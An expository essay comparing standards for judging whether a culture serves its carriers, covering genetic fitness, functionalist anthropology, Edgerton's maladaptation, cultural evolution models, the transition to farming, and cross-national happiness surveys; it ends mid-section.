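# Standards for judging whether a culture serves the people who carry it

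## What does it mean for a culture to serve the people who carry it?

A culture is the set of beliefs, practices, values and skills that people learn from one another and pass on. Anthropologists, philosophers and political critics call cultures healthy or sick, adaptive or maladaptive, liberating or oppressive. Each of these judgments depends on a standard for what counts as serving people well or badly, and the people who make them often leave that standard unstated. Observers who use different standards can agree on every fact about a society and still disagree about whether its culture serves the people in it.

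A cultural variant is one version of a belief or practice, such as burying the dead rather than burning them, that competes with other versions for learners. Carriers are the people who hold a culture or a variant and pass it on. They rarely hold all of it with equal conviction. The anthropologist Thomas Weisner points out in *Culture Matters* (2000), a collection on culture and economic progress, that children learn their culture through mixed messages and often resist it. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have long disputed whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in something else. The alignment of a culture is the degree to which it produces what is good for its carriers, or what they want, and this definition leaves open which of the two is the standard.

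### The candidate standards

Genetic fitness is the expected contribution of a person or trait to later generations, through surviving descendants and those of kin. In the strict sense, a practice is adaptive if it raises fitness and maladaptive if it lowers it. Happiness matters to fitness only where it affects survival or reproduction.

Subjective well-being means people's own ratings of their lives and feelings, which researchers usually collect by survey. By this measure, a culture does well when its carriers say their lives are going well. Carriers of a culture with very few children might rate their lives highly, which is one reason the worldwide fall in birth rates is hard to judge.

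Other writers prefer an objective list theory, which holds that certain things, such as health or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A closely related view lists capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something a person may value, such as taking part in politics. A person who has no say in whom she marries may lack something on either kind of list, even if she is content.

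People reflectively endorse their culture if they would still approve of it when well informed, free from pressure and aware of how they came to approve of it. Ordinary approval is easy to observe, but anyone who uses this standard has to infer reflective endorsement, because it depends partly on what people would say in conditions they have never been in.

Finally, group survival can mean the persistence of a population, its organisation or its tradition, and any standard based on it must specify which. One often persists without the others. For example, a people can outlive its state, and a religion can outlive the people who founded it.

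### Functional for whom?

Much of the modern argument goes back to functionalism, a school of anthropology and sociology whose members studied customs by asking what each custom does. They disagreed about whom, or what, customs serve.

Malinowski (1961), in *A Scientific Theory of Culture and Other Essays*, first published in 1944, started from the needs of the human body. People have to eat, keep warm, stay reasonably clean and reproduce. They meet these needs by cooperating and making things, and so build an artificial environment, which Malinowski called culture. His definition is wider than the one above because it includes tools and consumer goods. This environment then creates derived needs. People have to teach the young, keep order and replace worn-out equipment, while knowledge, religion and magic meet what he called integrative needs. In his account, the function of an activity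 is to satisfy a basic or derived need, and the basic needs of individuals and of the species set a minimum that every culture must meet.

That minimum is a low standard, since every surviving people has more or less met it, including some whose members go hungry or live in fear. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton later made this point against functionalists generally in *Sick Societies* (1992), where he compared calling every known society well adapted to calling all living humans equally healthy because they are alive.

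Radcliffe-Brown, in *On the Concept of Function in Social Science* (1935), defined function in relation to the social structure, whereas Malinowski defined it in relation to the individual. He compared a society to an organism, which keeps its structure while its cells are replaced. In his view, a funeral ceremony or the punishment of a crime has a function insofar as it helps the network of relations among people to continue. He wanted to replace "needs" with "necessary conditions of existence" to avoid implying purpose.

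Comparing a society to an organism suggests that societies can be healthy or diseased, but Radcliffe-Brown was careful about how far to take the comparison. A doctor can define disease partly as what threatens to kill an animal, but societies seldom die in that way. They change type, which animals cannot do, or larger societies absorb them. He proposed instead to identify social health with inner consistency, meaning that the parts of a social system work together without persistent conflicts that nobody can resolve or regulate. He admitted that no one could yet measure this. In a footnote he added that a tribe practising cannibalism and sorcery might have more functional unity than the United States of 1935, but that this would not show which society was better.

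Not all of his successors were so restrained. In a chapter of *Culture Matters*, Edgerton describes ethnographic writers who presumed that almost any long-standing custom must be useful, including initiation rites in which men slash open the urethra. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1975 for presuming that a bizarre custom would make "adaptive sense" to anyone who understood it. In this literature, the meaning of "adaptive" shifts between fitness, social order and the welfare of the people concerned, so writers easily credit a custom that promotes one of these with promoting the others.

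The sociologist Robert Merton had challenged the presumption well before then. In the passages from 1968 that *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* collects, he observes that a custom may be functional for some groups in a society and dysfunctional for others, so an analyst must specify whether it benefits individuals, a subgroup or the whole society. Merton was willing to assume provisionally that a lasting custom has, on balance, useful consequences, either for the society as a unit or for subgroups powerful enough to keep the custom going by coercion or persuasion. Slavery could therefore last for centuries because it served such subgroups.

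He also saw that the "net balance" could not yet be calculated, since sociologists had no developed method for adding up the consequences. Even with a complete list of consequences, they would still need a unit of measurement and a rule for how much each person counts to weigh a master's gain against a slave's loss.

### Three definitions of maladaptation

In *Sick Societies*, Edgerton tries to judge customs as well as explain them. Much of the book attacks relativism, the view that outsiders have no valid standard for judging another culture. The book is useful here for its definitions of maladaptation, which Bertonneau (2009) quotes in full in *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited*.

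The first defines maladaptation as "the failure of a population or its culture to survive" because some of its beliefs or institutions are inadequate or harmful. The second applies when enough members are "sufficiently dissatisfied" with their institutions or beliefs to threaten their society's viability. The third covers beliefs and practices that "so seriously impair the physical or mental health" of members that they cannot meet their own needs or maintain their social or cultural system.

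These are three different standards, though Edgerton offers them as complementary. The first is group survival, and the phrase "a population or its culture" covers both the survival of the people and the survival of their culture. According to notes on *Sick Societies*, Edgerton also cites the anthropologist David Aberle's conditions for the end of a society: the extinction or dispersal of its members, their loss of the will to survive, a war of all against all, and absorption into another society. After absorption, every member may still be alive, and some may be better off.

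Dissatisfaction belongs with subjective well-being and endorsement, but Edgerton counts it only once it endangers the society, so a miserable but obedient population would not meet this criterion. Impaired health belongs to an objective list. It also has a threshold, but a lower one, since it counts once people cannot meet their own needs. None of the three criteria is genetic fitness, although Edgerton's term is Darwinian.

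Edgerton's cases show that a culture can meet some of the definitions without meeting others. The Oneida Colony, a religious commune that John H. Noyes founded in New York State in 1848, practised group marriage under strict rules. Noyes forbade lasting attachments, even between mothers and children, and came to allow young men sex only with women past menopause. The members rebelled, Noyes fled to Canada and the colony dissolved in 1879. Bertonneau classes it as maladapted under the first two definitions, although its members survived the dissolution.

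Duddie's Branch, a hollow in eastern Kentucky where 238 people lived in the mid-twentieth century, is nearly the opposite case. Its children were malnourished and had lice, families had no latrines, and the community got by on food from county and state welfare. Bertonneau places it under the third definition. But its people were fiercely loyal to their way of life, so it passes the test of dissatisfaction.

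Edgerton's chapter gives an example of a third combination. Prophets in a southern African kingdom told people to kill all their cattle and plant no crops. Dissatisfaction with this teaching would have saved those who obeyed, but they expected a golden age, and the resulting famine destroyed the kingdom.

Edgerton mostly stops applying his thresholds when he moves from definitions to examples. Kirkus Reviews (1992) summarised his maladaptations as customs that compromise a people's well-being, such as food taboos that lead to poor diets. Such customs are reasonable to study, but compromising well-being is a far weaker charge than failing to survive. The same reviewer complained that his account of how societies collapse was circular. The survival definition makes this mistake easy. If maladaptation means failing to survive, calling a vanished society maladapted doesn't explain why it vanished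 until someone shows independently which belief did the damage, and how.

In *Can Societies Be Ill?*, the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser criticizes the health definition, which calls a society sick whenever its conditions damage its members' health. He finds this too narrow and holds that having many ill members does not by itself make a society ill. Someone asking about welfare can accept this without giving up much. If a culture makes the people who carry it ill, that counts against the culture, whether or not the society as a whole should be called sick.

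### Spread, scope and comparison

Explaining why a practice spread is different from judging it. Norenzayan, Schaller and Heine (2006) trace culture to psychological capacities such as imitation, conformity and communication, and ask why some beliefs become common while others do not. That process doesn't guarantee that the learner benefits. People can copy a harmful custom because everyone around them follows it, or because a powerful group makes them. Their reasons for following a custom don't reliably show whether it benefits them either, because motives and effects vary independently, as Merton (1957) argued in *Manifest and Latent Functions*. A custom that began in superstition, for example, may do a great deal of good.

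Judging one practice is also different from judging a whole culture, and anthropologists have disagreed about whether the first is possible. Alfred Kroeber held that cultural traits are mostly independent, because fieldworkers find them separately as well as together. Some Christian denominations, for example, baptise without hearing confession. Malinowski thought that trying to isolate single traits was a fundamental misunderstanding, and he took the organised institution as the smallest real unit. Radcliffe-Brown warned that the same practice can have different functions in different settings, as celibacy does in the early Christian Church and in the modern Roman Catholic Church.

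Kroeber's evidence shows that people can have one trait without another, but not that the trait has the same effects with or without the other. A judge of practices needs to know those effects, so a verdict on a practice has to specify its setting. A verdict on a whole culture also requires some way of adding up the practices, which is Merton's net balance again. Edgerton believed that every society keeps some customs that harm at least some of its members. If so, we learn rather little about a whole culture by finding one such custom.

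Whether a culture serves its carriers also depends on what it is compared with. The textbook chapter *Natural Selection and Adaptation* gives biologists' definition of an adaptation as a characteristic that enhances survival or reproduction relative to alternative forms of the same characteristic. Discussions of culture often leave out the alternative. Almost any culture serves its carriers better than no culture at all, because people without shared skills would soon starve, but the same culture may do badly compared with a rival culture or with a reform that its carriers could actually bring about.

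In their classic ethnography of the Navaho, Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton acknowledged that the belief in witches caused fear, violence and tragic suffering. They still defended it because it let people turn their hostility away from friends and relatives and kept the rich from gaining too much power. Edgerton replies that they never considered why the Navaho needed witches for this when other societies had found less painful solutions, which Merton calls functional alternatives. The reply is a good one, but a solution that works in one society may not be available to another.

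Sometimes a better alternative is plainly attainable. Edgerton reports that Hawaiian priests and aristocrats abolished their own system of food taboos, and that among the Sebei of Uganda a prophet named Matui reduced violence between clans by introducing a ritual in which the men of a parish swore off certain acts. He also describes a Pawnee chief who tried without success to abolish human sacrifice, so the claim that an alternative is attainable needs its own evidence. If the comparison isn't limited to attainable alternatives, it drifts towards perfection. Edgerton says that no population on record has met all its members' needs to their own satisfaction, so every culture would fail and the standard could not distinguish between them.

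### An initiation rite

Suppose a village puts every fourteen-year-old boy through a month of cutting and exposure. One boy in fifty dies. The survivors trust one another completely, and they all fight when neighbours raid.

Whether the rite increases genetic fitness depends on the raids. If raiders would otherwise kill one young man in ten before he had children, the rite probably leaves the group with more descendants; if they would kill one in two hundred, it does not. The rite may well score highly in surveys, since grown men value the comradeship and the boys who died can't be surveyed. On a list of goods, the injuries and the boys' inability to refuse count against the rite and the safety of everyone in the village counts in its favour, so whoever draws up the list must say whether one entry can offset another. Endorsement depends on what the men would think of the rite if they learned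 that a people two valleys away bind their young men just as tightly through a season of herding in which nobody dies. As for group survival, the village is still there, but that may be because it stands on a steep hill.

If the raids stop, the rite can no longer be justified by its effect on fitness. It then helps the village survive only in whatever other ways the men's loyalty is useful, though the men's own opinion of the rite may not change at all.

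## Is a culture working if its carriers leave more descendants?

Judging the initiation rite by genetic fitness meant comparing the deaths it prevented with the deaths it caused. That simplicity is a large part of the standard's appeal. Anthropologists can estimate fitness by asking people about births and deaths. *Demography of grandmothering* (Page, Dyble and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 161 women of the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the northern Philippines, who reported 632 living and 210 dead children. These figures only approximate fitness, since they leave out grandchildren and the help that people give their kin, but an observer can collect them without taking a view on what makes a life go well.

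Fitness is also the benchmark in dual inheritance theory, which holds that people inherit both genes and culture, and that each evolves and affects the other. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled mathematically how cultural variants spread in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson extended the approach in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and, for general readers, in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). They wanted to explain, among other things, why our ancestors evolved a capacity for culture. Large brains use a lot of energy and long childhoods delay reproduction, so natural selection would have favoured them only if those who learned from others left more descendants than those who did not.

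In an interview with Walker in *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Richerson says that genes and culture influence each other. Culture creates selection pressure for genes that steer learning towards whatever increases fitness, an idea he credits to the biologist E. O. Wilson. Culture also changes which genes do well. Richerson suspects that people became more cooperative by nature because, over hundreds of thousands of years, their societies punished those who would not cooperate.

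### The argument from natural origins

Boyd and Richerson used the name "argument from natural origins" for the claim that if selection built the capacity for culture, culture must generally raise fitness. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) sets out the reasoning: if culturally acquired behaviour tended to reduce fitness, natural selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture, so behaviour should tend to enhance fitness whether or not people learn it from one another. If sound, this argument would give some support to Campbell's presumption that even a bizarre custom makes adaptive sense.

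Rogers tested it on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. Snerdwumps live in an environment with two possible states, each of which calls for a different behaviour. In the example Rogers plots, an animal that behaves correctly has a fitness of 2, one that behaves wrongly has a fitness of 0, and one that guesses averages 1. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, which always find the correct behaviour but lose 0.9 to the time, energy and danger involved, leaving them with a fitness of 1.1. The others avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation, but the information they get may be out of date. In each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of a disturbance, after which the environment is equally likely to be in either state.

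A lone copier does well because everyone it could copy found the right behaviour only one generation ago. It has a 20 per cent chance of meeting an undisturbed environment and otherwise does no better than guessing, so its expected fitness is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. This is higher than 1.1, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old.

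Let p be the share of copiers. The chance that a copied behaviour goes back exactly t generations to an individual learner is p^(t−1) × (1 − p), and the chance of no disturbance in that time is 0.2^t. Multiplying these and adding up the results for every value of t gives the expected fitness of a copier:

1 + 0.2(1 − p) / (1 − 0.2p)

This falls from 1.2, when copiers are very rare, to 1, when nobody checks the environment. It equals 1.1 when p is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Selection stops there because neither way of learning has an advantage. The population's average fitness is then 1.1, the same as before any snerdwump copied another.

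Before copying evolved, every snerdwump behaved rightly, but at equilibrium a quarter of them behave wrongly. Average fitness stays the same only because the copiers are spared the effort of finding things out. So natural selection can produce a capacity for culture that doesn't raise the population's fitness, and the argument from natural origins fails as a general principle.

Rogers was just as critical of those who thought biology was irrelevant to culture. In his model, learned behaviour always matches the environment to some degree, and it matches closely when individual learning is nearly as efficient as copying. He suggested this may be why simple evolutionary models correctly predicted which foods Aché foragers in Paraguay pursue. The availability of foods changes quickly, so tradition is a poor guide and people have to learn for themselves. He expected such models to do worse with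 hunting techniques, which go out of date slowly and are easier to copy than to invent.

Snerdwumps also lack much of what makes human culture useful. They don't prefer to copy successful animals, they can't switch strategy when their information is bad, and they never improve on what they copy. Rogers lists these omissions himself and takes it as widely agreed that human culture is adaptive, but he denies that its origin in natural selection is enough to explain why. Later modellers have looked for what the model is missing. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* finds that adding age groups is not enough. It points to earlier work showing that culture raises average fitness only if it reduces the fitness individuals lose by learning for themselves or makes that learning more accurate. Copying first and investigating only if the result is unsatisfactory does better than pure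 copying or pure individual learning.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, mainly emphasize that culture accumulates improvements. No Inuit hunter could have invented the kayak from scratch, but each generation could copy the existing design and occasionally improve it. Over many generations, this produced a boat that weighed as little as 15 kilograms and was safe in Arctic seas. But a learner can't test most of what he copies. A young Aleut can try one or two changes to a kayak, but so few trials will teach him little about which design is best, and it is harder still to test whether witchcraft works or how many husbands a woman should have. Selection has therefore favoured people who mostly accept what those around them do. Boyd and Richerson argue that this credulity also leads people to adopt beliefs that reduce fitness, and that selection could not remove it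 without also removing the ability to build up designs like the kayak.

### How a variant spreads while costing its carriers children

Credulity explains how people can come to adopt a variant that reduces their fitness. Whether it then spreads depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can learn from teachers, priests, friends and strangers, so a variant that leads its carriers to have fewer children can still spread if they convert enough other people.

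Suppose that the variant is still rare and that people without it exactly replace themselves, leaving one adult child each on average once we divide every child between its two parents. Carriers pay a fitness cost s, so they leave 1 − s children each. A share b of those children keep the variant when they grow up, and each carrier also converts c outsiders. The number of carriers therefore multiplies in every generation by

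(1 − s) × b + c

If a variant reduces fitness by 20 per cent (s = 0.2), a thousand carriers leave 800 children. If all the children keep the variant (b = 1) and carriers convert one outsider for every four carriers (c = 0.25), the next generation has 800 + 250 = 1,050 carriers. The growth factor is 1.05, and after twenty generations there are about 2,650 carriers. If only nine in ten children keep the variant (b = 0.9), the next generation has 720 + 250 = 970 carriers. The growth factor is then 0.97, and after twenty generations about 540 carriers are left.

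Both variants reduce their carriers' number of children by the same amount, but one spreads and the other dies out. A variant's cultural fitness is the rate at which it gains carriers, which here is the whole growth factor. Its carriers' genetic fitness is only the 1 − s part. An observer who sees a practice spreading can therefore infer that its cultural fitness is high, but can't infer anything about its carriers' genetic fitness without further evidence.

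When s = 1, the carriers have no children. The factor is then c, so each carrier has to convert at least one outsider in a lifetime. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect, as one that failed to recruit enough followers. Orders of celibate monks have lasted far longer by recruiting from families who have children.

The formula holds only while the variant is rare, because converts become scarcer as outsiders do. Suppose the first variant has b = 1 and conversions fall in proportion to the share of outsiders left in the population. The number of carriers then stops growing once they make up a fifth of the population, but their share keeps rising because conversion reduces the number of outsiders even faster. In the end nearly everyone carries the variant, hardly anyone is left to convert, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. A variant can therefore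 spread to nearly everyone and still have fewer carriers each generation. This outcome depends on every child keeping the variant. In practice some children would probably drop it, and any outsiders who were hard to convert would have larger families than the carriers.

The anthropologist William Durham classified the possible relations between genes and culture in *Coevolution* (1991). Rogers cites an earlier work of Durham's for the view that culture must on average enhance fitness, but the later classification leaves room for exceptions. Durham distinguished five relations:

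- Genetic mediation: inherited traits influence which cultural variants catch on. The way human eyes and brains process colour, for example, affects which colour words languages have.
- Cultural mediation: a cultural practice changes which genes selection favours.
- Enhancement: a variant spreads and also raises its carriers' genetic fitness.
- Neutrality: a variant spreads without affecting genetic fitness either way.
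- Opposition: a variant spreads although it lowers genetic fitness.

Farming probably provides cases of cultural mediation. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* links denser settlement and standing water to mosquito-borne disease, and so to selection over the last 5,000 years for inherited blood disorders that protect against malaria. The variant with a growth factor of 1.05 is a case of opposition. Durham expected enhancement where people choose freely among variants, and looked for opposition especially where some people impose variants on others. Merton's slaveholders had that kind of power, and they would have cared about the slaves' fitness mainly because the slaves were their property.

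How much real cultures work against their carriers' reproduction is uncertain. Irons (2009), in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, criticizes Richerson and Boyd for relying too much on hypothetical cases and doing little to test their models. He argues that they need more cases that are both widespread and long established to show that culture itself generates a great deal of maladaptation. Modern low fertility is too recent to be strong evidence, since Irons thinks it may come from evolved psychology misfiring in a new environment. The arithmetic shows that maladaptive variants can spread, but not that they are common.

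### The adoption of farming

Farming began to replace foraging in several parts of the world roughly ten thousand years ago. The change appears to have increased the number of descendants people left while making them less healthy.

Much of the evidence comes from bones. In the 1980s, researchers found that adults became shorter and markers of bone disease became more common in many places where farming began. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later work has largely confirmed this, although in a few places height held steady or rose slightly for a while. The likely causes are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and the infections that come with living in one place. The decline in height was especially large in South Asia. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites an estimate of about 9 centimetres for men, but notes that the remains are too unevenly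 spread in time and place to compare directly with those from other regions.

*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) compared the height, body mass and limb proportions of 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth suffered after farming arrived and then recovered gradually over about 6,000 years, or some two hundred generations. Any eventual health benefit from farming therefore came far too late for the people who took it up.

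Bones are an imperfect record of health. Lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with one may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. Small bodies can also have more than one explanation. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes early farmers in the central Mediterranean who were smaller than the foragers before them while their population was growing. Childhood disease may have diverted energy from growth to immune defence. Their bodies may also have used some of that energy for reproduction instead of growth, in which case the same trade-off made them shorter and their families larger.

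*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises the archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's proposal that the population grew in two stages. First, cereals and a settled life allowed women to have more children, and populations grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Even at the lower rate, a population doubles in about seventy years. Then deaths rose too, especially among infants, because of new diseases, contaminated surroundings, shorter breastfeeding and poorer food. Eventually deaths caught up with births and growth stopped. If this is right, the gain in average fitness was temporary. Once growth had stopped, the average farmer left about one replacement, as the average forager had long before, but lived in worse health.

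Farming may not have caused all of the growth. In *An earlier revolution*, Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017) used the genomes of present-day populations in Africa and Asia to estimate past effective population sizes, roughly the number of people who contributed genes to later generations. The ancestors of food producers already had larger populations than the ancestors of foragers 20,000 years ago, well before anyone farmed. The gap widened around or just before the time food production began. Perhaps population growth led some groups to take up farming.

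Skeletons can't show how many children a woman had, so it helps to look at living people who are making a similar change. The Agta fish, hunt and gather, and some of them also grow crops. Some live in temporary shelters and move often, while others live in camps with permanent houses and perhaps a well or a church. *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion* (Page, Viguier and colleagues, 2016) reports blood tests of 345 Agta and compares their health, births and child deaths across more and less settled camps.

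Viral infections and parasitic worms were more common where people had settled. In large camps whose members seldom moved, people were 2.8 times as likely to have a raised count of the white blood cells that indicate a viral infection. Mothers in permanent camps had a child mortality rate 63 per cent higher than mothers in temporary ones. But settled women also had more children, even after the researchers allowed for age. Page and colleagues give total fertility rates in their 2025 paper of 7.7 births for settled mothers and 6.6 for mobile ones. (A total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the birth rates of a given period.)

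These birth rates alone would not show that settling raised fitness, because a woman who has 7.7 children and loses two in five ends up with fewer survivors than a woman who has 6.6 and loses one in four. But Page and colleagues also measured overall reproductive success in the 2016 study, and found that it rose both with settlement and with taking part in cultivation. They conclude that mothers traded some of their children's chances of survival for more births. The women need not have intended this trade, since changes in diet and workload could have produced it.

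The study compares different people in different camps, so it can't rule out that healthier or more fertile women were more likely to settle. Modern Agta also trade and work for wages, which makes them an imperfect stand-in for the first farmers. A much larger comparison suggests caution in generalising from them. In *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 10,250 women in 27 small-scale societies. Societies that anthropologists label as farmers did not have higher fertility than the rest. The estimated averages were 4.6 children for hunter-gatherers, 5.6 for people who practise simple cultivation and 4.1 for intensive farmers, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Among individual women, however, those whose share of farming activities was one standard deviation higher had, as expected,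 more children, by about a third of a child on average, although this did not hold in every society.

Work by Mark Dyble and others, described by the University of Cambridge, found that Agta who do more agricultural work also have less leisure. Settled Agta are sicker and busier than their mobile neighbours, and more of their children die, but they are doing better by the measure of fitness.

### From "maladaptive" to "bad"

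A child's death lowers a parent's fitness only through the loss of a descendant. A mother who bears eight children and loses three therefore has higher fitness than one who bears four and raises them all. Few parents would think the first mother's culture had served her better, and their judgment would not rest on a mistake about biology.

Fitness explains why people have many of their desires and abilities, and it helps predict what they will do. But knowing where a desire came from doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue whatever it was good for in the past. Selection presumably gave people a taste for sugar because sweet foods were nourishing, but someone can have a sweet tooth without valuing calories. Similarly, parental feelings evolved because they increased the number of surviving descendants, but parents can love their children without wanting as many descendants as possible.

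Defenders of fitness can answer that many people care about their descendants. A culture that leaves these people childless against their wishes has failed them badly. But it has failed them because they lack children they wanted, and fitness measures this poorly. A couple who adopt a stranger's child may get everything they hoped for without adding to their genetic fitness. A man who fathers fifty children through a sperm bank and never learns of them has very high fitness and may get nothing from it.

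Another defence treats fitness as an indicator of welfare. Hunger, injury and disease tend to make people less likely to survive and reproduce, so we might expect practices that raise fitness to be good for people in other ways too. They often are. A seaworthy kayak, for example, is good for a hunter by any standard. But the indicator is least reliable when a practice changes the number of births, because a large enough increase in births can raise fitness despite a great deal of illness and death, as seems to have happened with farming.

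We also can't safely infer that a custom is good because it is adaptive. Richerson and Boyd offered witchcraft beliefs as an example of maladaptive culture, partly because such beliefs lead people to kill the innocent. Irons objects that this confuses what is socially desirable with what is adaptive. An accuser who has a rival killed as a witch may gain power and resources, and so leave more descendants, while the victim leaves fewer. The custom is then adaptive for some of its carriers and maladaptive for others. It could raise or lower average fitness, but we can condemn the killings without knowing which.

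Irons does accept one of their cases, the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many of their own people as witches that they came close to extinction. The best argument for paying attention to fitness draws on cases like this. A culture whose carriers leave too few descendants can't deliver any other good, because happiness, health, knowledge and freedom all need living people to enjoy them. So even someone who cares nothing for genes has a reason to care whether there will be a next generation.

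This argument supports having enough descendants, which is a much weaker requirement than having more. If two cultures have equally healthy and content members, but one keeps a steady population while the other doubles every century, both will still have people to carry them. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the growing one. Preferring it requires the belief that adding people is good in itself, which is a separate claim about whose benefit counts.

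The next carriers also do not have to be descendants of the present ones. Long-lived celibate orders show this, though no such order could survive if everyone in the world joined it. A culture needs people to learn it, and most often these are its carriers' descendants.

How long a shrinking population would take to die out also matters. A population of ten million that shrinks by a fifth each generation still has about a million members after ten generations, and takes just over forty to fall to a thousand. People can change their customs many times over such a period. Low fitness in one generation is a warning about what will happen if nothing changes, and it is far more urgent for a band of two hundred, as the Gebusi case suggests, than for a large nation.

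The number of descendants a group needs can also depend on its neighbours. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* describes a sequencing study of 34 Asian hunter-gatherer groups, which found that the effective population size of 27 of them fell after agriculture came to their region. The decline was clearest among islanders and groups displaced to forested highlands and plateaus that were poor for farming. Before that, their ways of life may have kept their numbers steady for thousands of years. Losing good land to farmers gave foragers reason to worry about the farmers' birth rate, but not to think that the farmers lived better.

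## Can people's ratings of their own lives be used to compare cultures?

Pollsters now ask people in most countries to rate their own lives, so anyone can compare Finland's ratings with Sierra Leone's. Using the ratings to compare the two cultures is harder. The question has to measure welfare, a rating of 7 has to mean roughly the same thing in both countries, and the difference in ratings has to come from the cultures rather than from, say, the economies.

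### What the surveys ask

The best-known question is the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on now. The polling company Gallup asks this question of about 1,000 people a year in each country it covers. The annual World Happiness Report, published by the University of Oxford, ranks countries by their average answer over three years. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), Finland came first for the ninth year running, with an average of 7.764.

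A plainer question, without the ladder, is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

Gallup also asks whether people had particular feelings during much of the previous day. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that contains the ranking, averages the answers into two scores, one for positive emotions (laughter, enjoyment and interest) and one for negative emotions (worry, sadness and anger).

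Composite indices combine several ratings. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries (counting Hong Kong as one), uses two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, *The Global Flourishing Study*, 2025). People rate their physical health, for example, and how well they understand their purpose in life. The index is the average of the twelve answers, or of ten if we leave out the two about money. Both versions include a rating of life satisfaction.

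These measures suit different theories of welfare. Hedonists, who hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, should care most about daily feelings, although a yes-or-no question about yesterday doesn't measure how strong a feeling was. The ladder comes closer to desire theories, on which people do well by getting what they want, because respondents decide for themselves what the best possible life would be. The life satisfaction question closely fits the view of some philosophers that welfare is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, though people who expect little may be satisfied with little. A composite index resembles an objective list, since researchers choose the entries and weight them equally whether or not respondents care about them.

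Most of the measures match the theories only loosely. On a desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they actually get what they want, but the ladder measures only whether they think they do. A woman whose business partner is secretly stealing from her may put herself on step nine. The flourishing index isn't a true objective list, because respondents rate themselves on every item. A man with undiagnosed heart disease can give his health a ten.

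### How the question changes the ranking

Finland is not in the Global Flourishing Study, so nobody can say where it would come on the flourishing index. But the World Happiness Report covers all 22 of the study's countries, and Gallup did the interviewing for both. Here are seven of them, with each country's rank among the 22:

| Country | Ladder | Rank | Flourishing, without the financial questions | Rank |
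|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 1 | 7.04 | 18 |
| Israel | 7.19 | 2 | 8.00 | 4 |
| Mexico | 6.97 | 3 | 8.19 | 2 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 13 | 5.93 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 14 | 8.47 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 4.79 | 18 | 7.82 | 5 |
| Egypt | 3.86 | 22 | 7.63 | 10 |

Israel and Mexico do well on both lists, but across all 22 countries the rank correlation between the lists is about −0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Most of the flourishing data come from 2023, while the ladder scores average 2023 to 2025, but this difference in dates is very unlikely to explain why Sweden's rank differs by seventeen places between the lists.

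Money explains part of this, since Sweden rises to 13th when the two financial questions are included, though Indonesia stays first and Japan last. Aaj News' *World's happiest country?* reports that Indonesia also led a 2026 Ipsos poll of 29 countries, with about 85 per cent of Indonesians calling themselves very or rather happy.

People may also interpret the two general questions, the ladder and life satisfaction, differently. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, using data from the Global Flourishing Study, which asked the same respondents both questions. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction had a higher average correlation than the ladder with the other eleven items of the index, with a gap ranging from 0.026 in Israel to 0.130 in the Philippines. Earlier research had found that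 the ladder makes people think mainly of money and status, so the team expected it to track the financial items better than life satisfaction did, but this was true in only eight countries.

Padgett and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer survey questions about life satisfaction, and suggest that the change might shift attention from Sweden to countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines. Their recommendation depends on whether the flourishing index is a good guide to welfare. Their correlations also compare people within one country, so they can't show which question ranks countries correctly.

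Ranking countries by feelings gives a different order again. Helliwell and colleagues find that six of the ten countries with the most frequent positive emotions are in Latin America and only one is in Western Europe. National income helps predict a country's ladder score but not how often its people laugh or enjoy themselves. Anyone judging which countries are doing best therefore has to choose a theory of welfare first.

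### High ratings on very little money

Ladder scores rise regularly with national income, but people in some low-income societies also report high life satisfaction. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with an income below 4,500 dollars per person averaged more than 5.5. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) presents answers to a life satisfaction question from 2,966 people at 19 sites where most families live by farming, herding, fishing or foraging. Only 64 per cent of the households received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated incomes from the market value of possessions such as motorbikes, fishing nets and cooking pots. At most sites the estimate was below 1,000 dollars per person a year.

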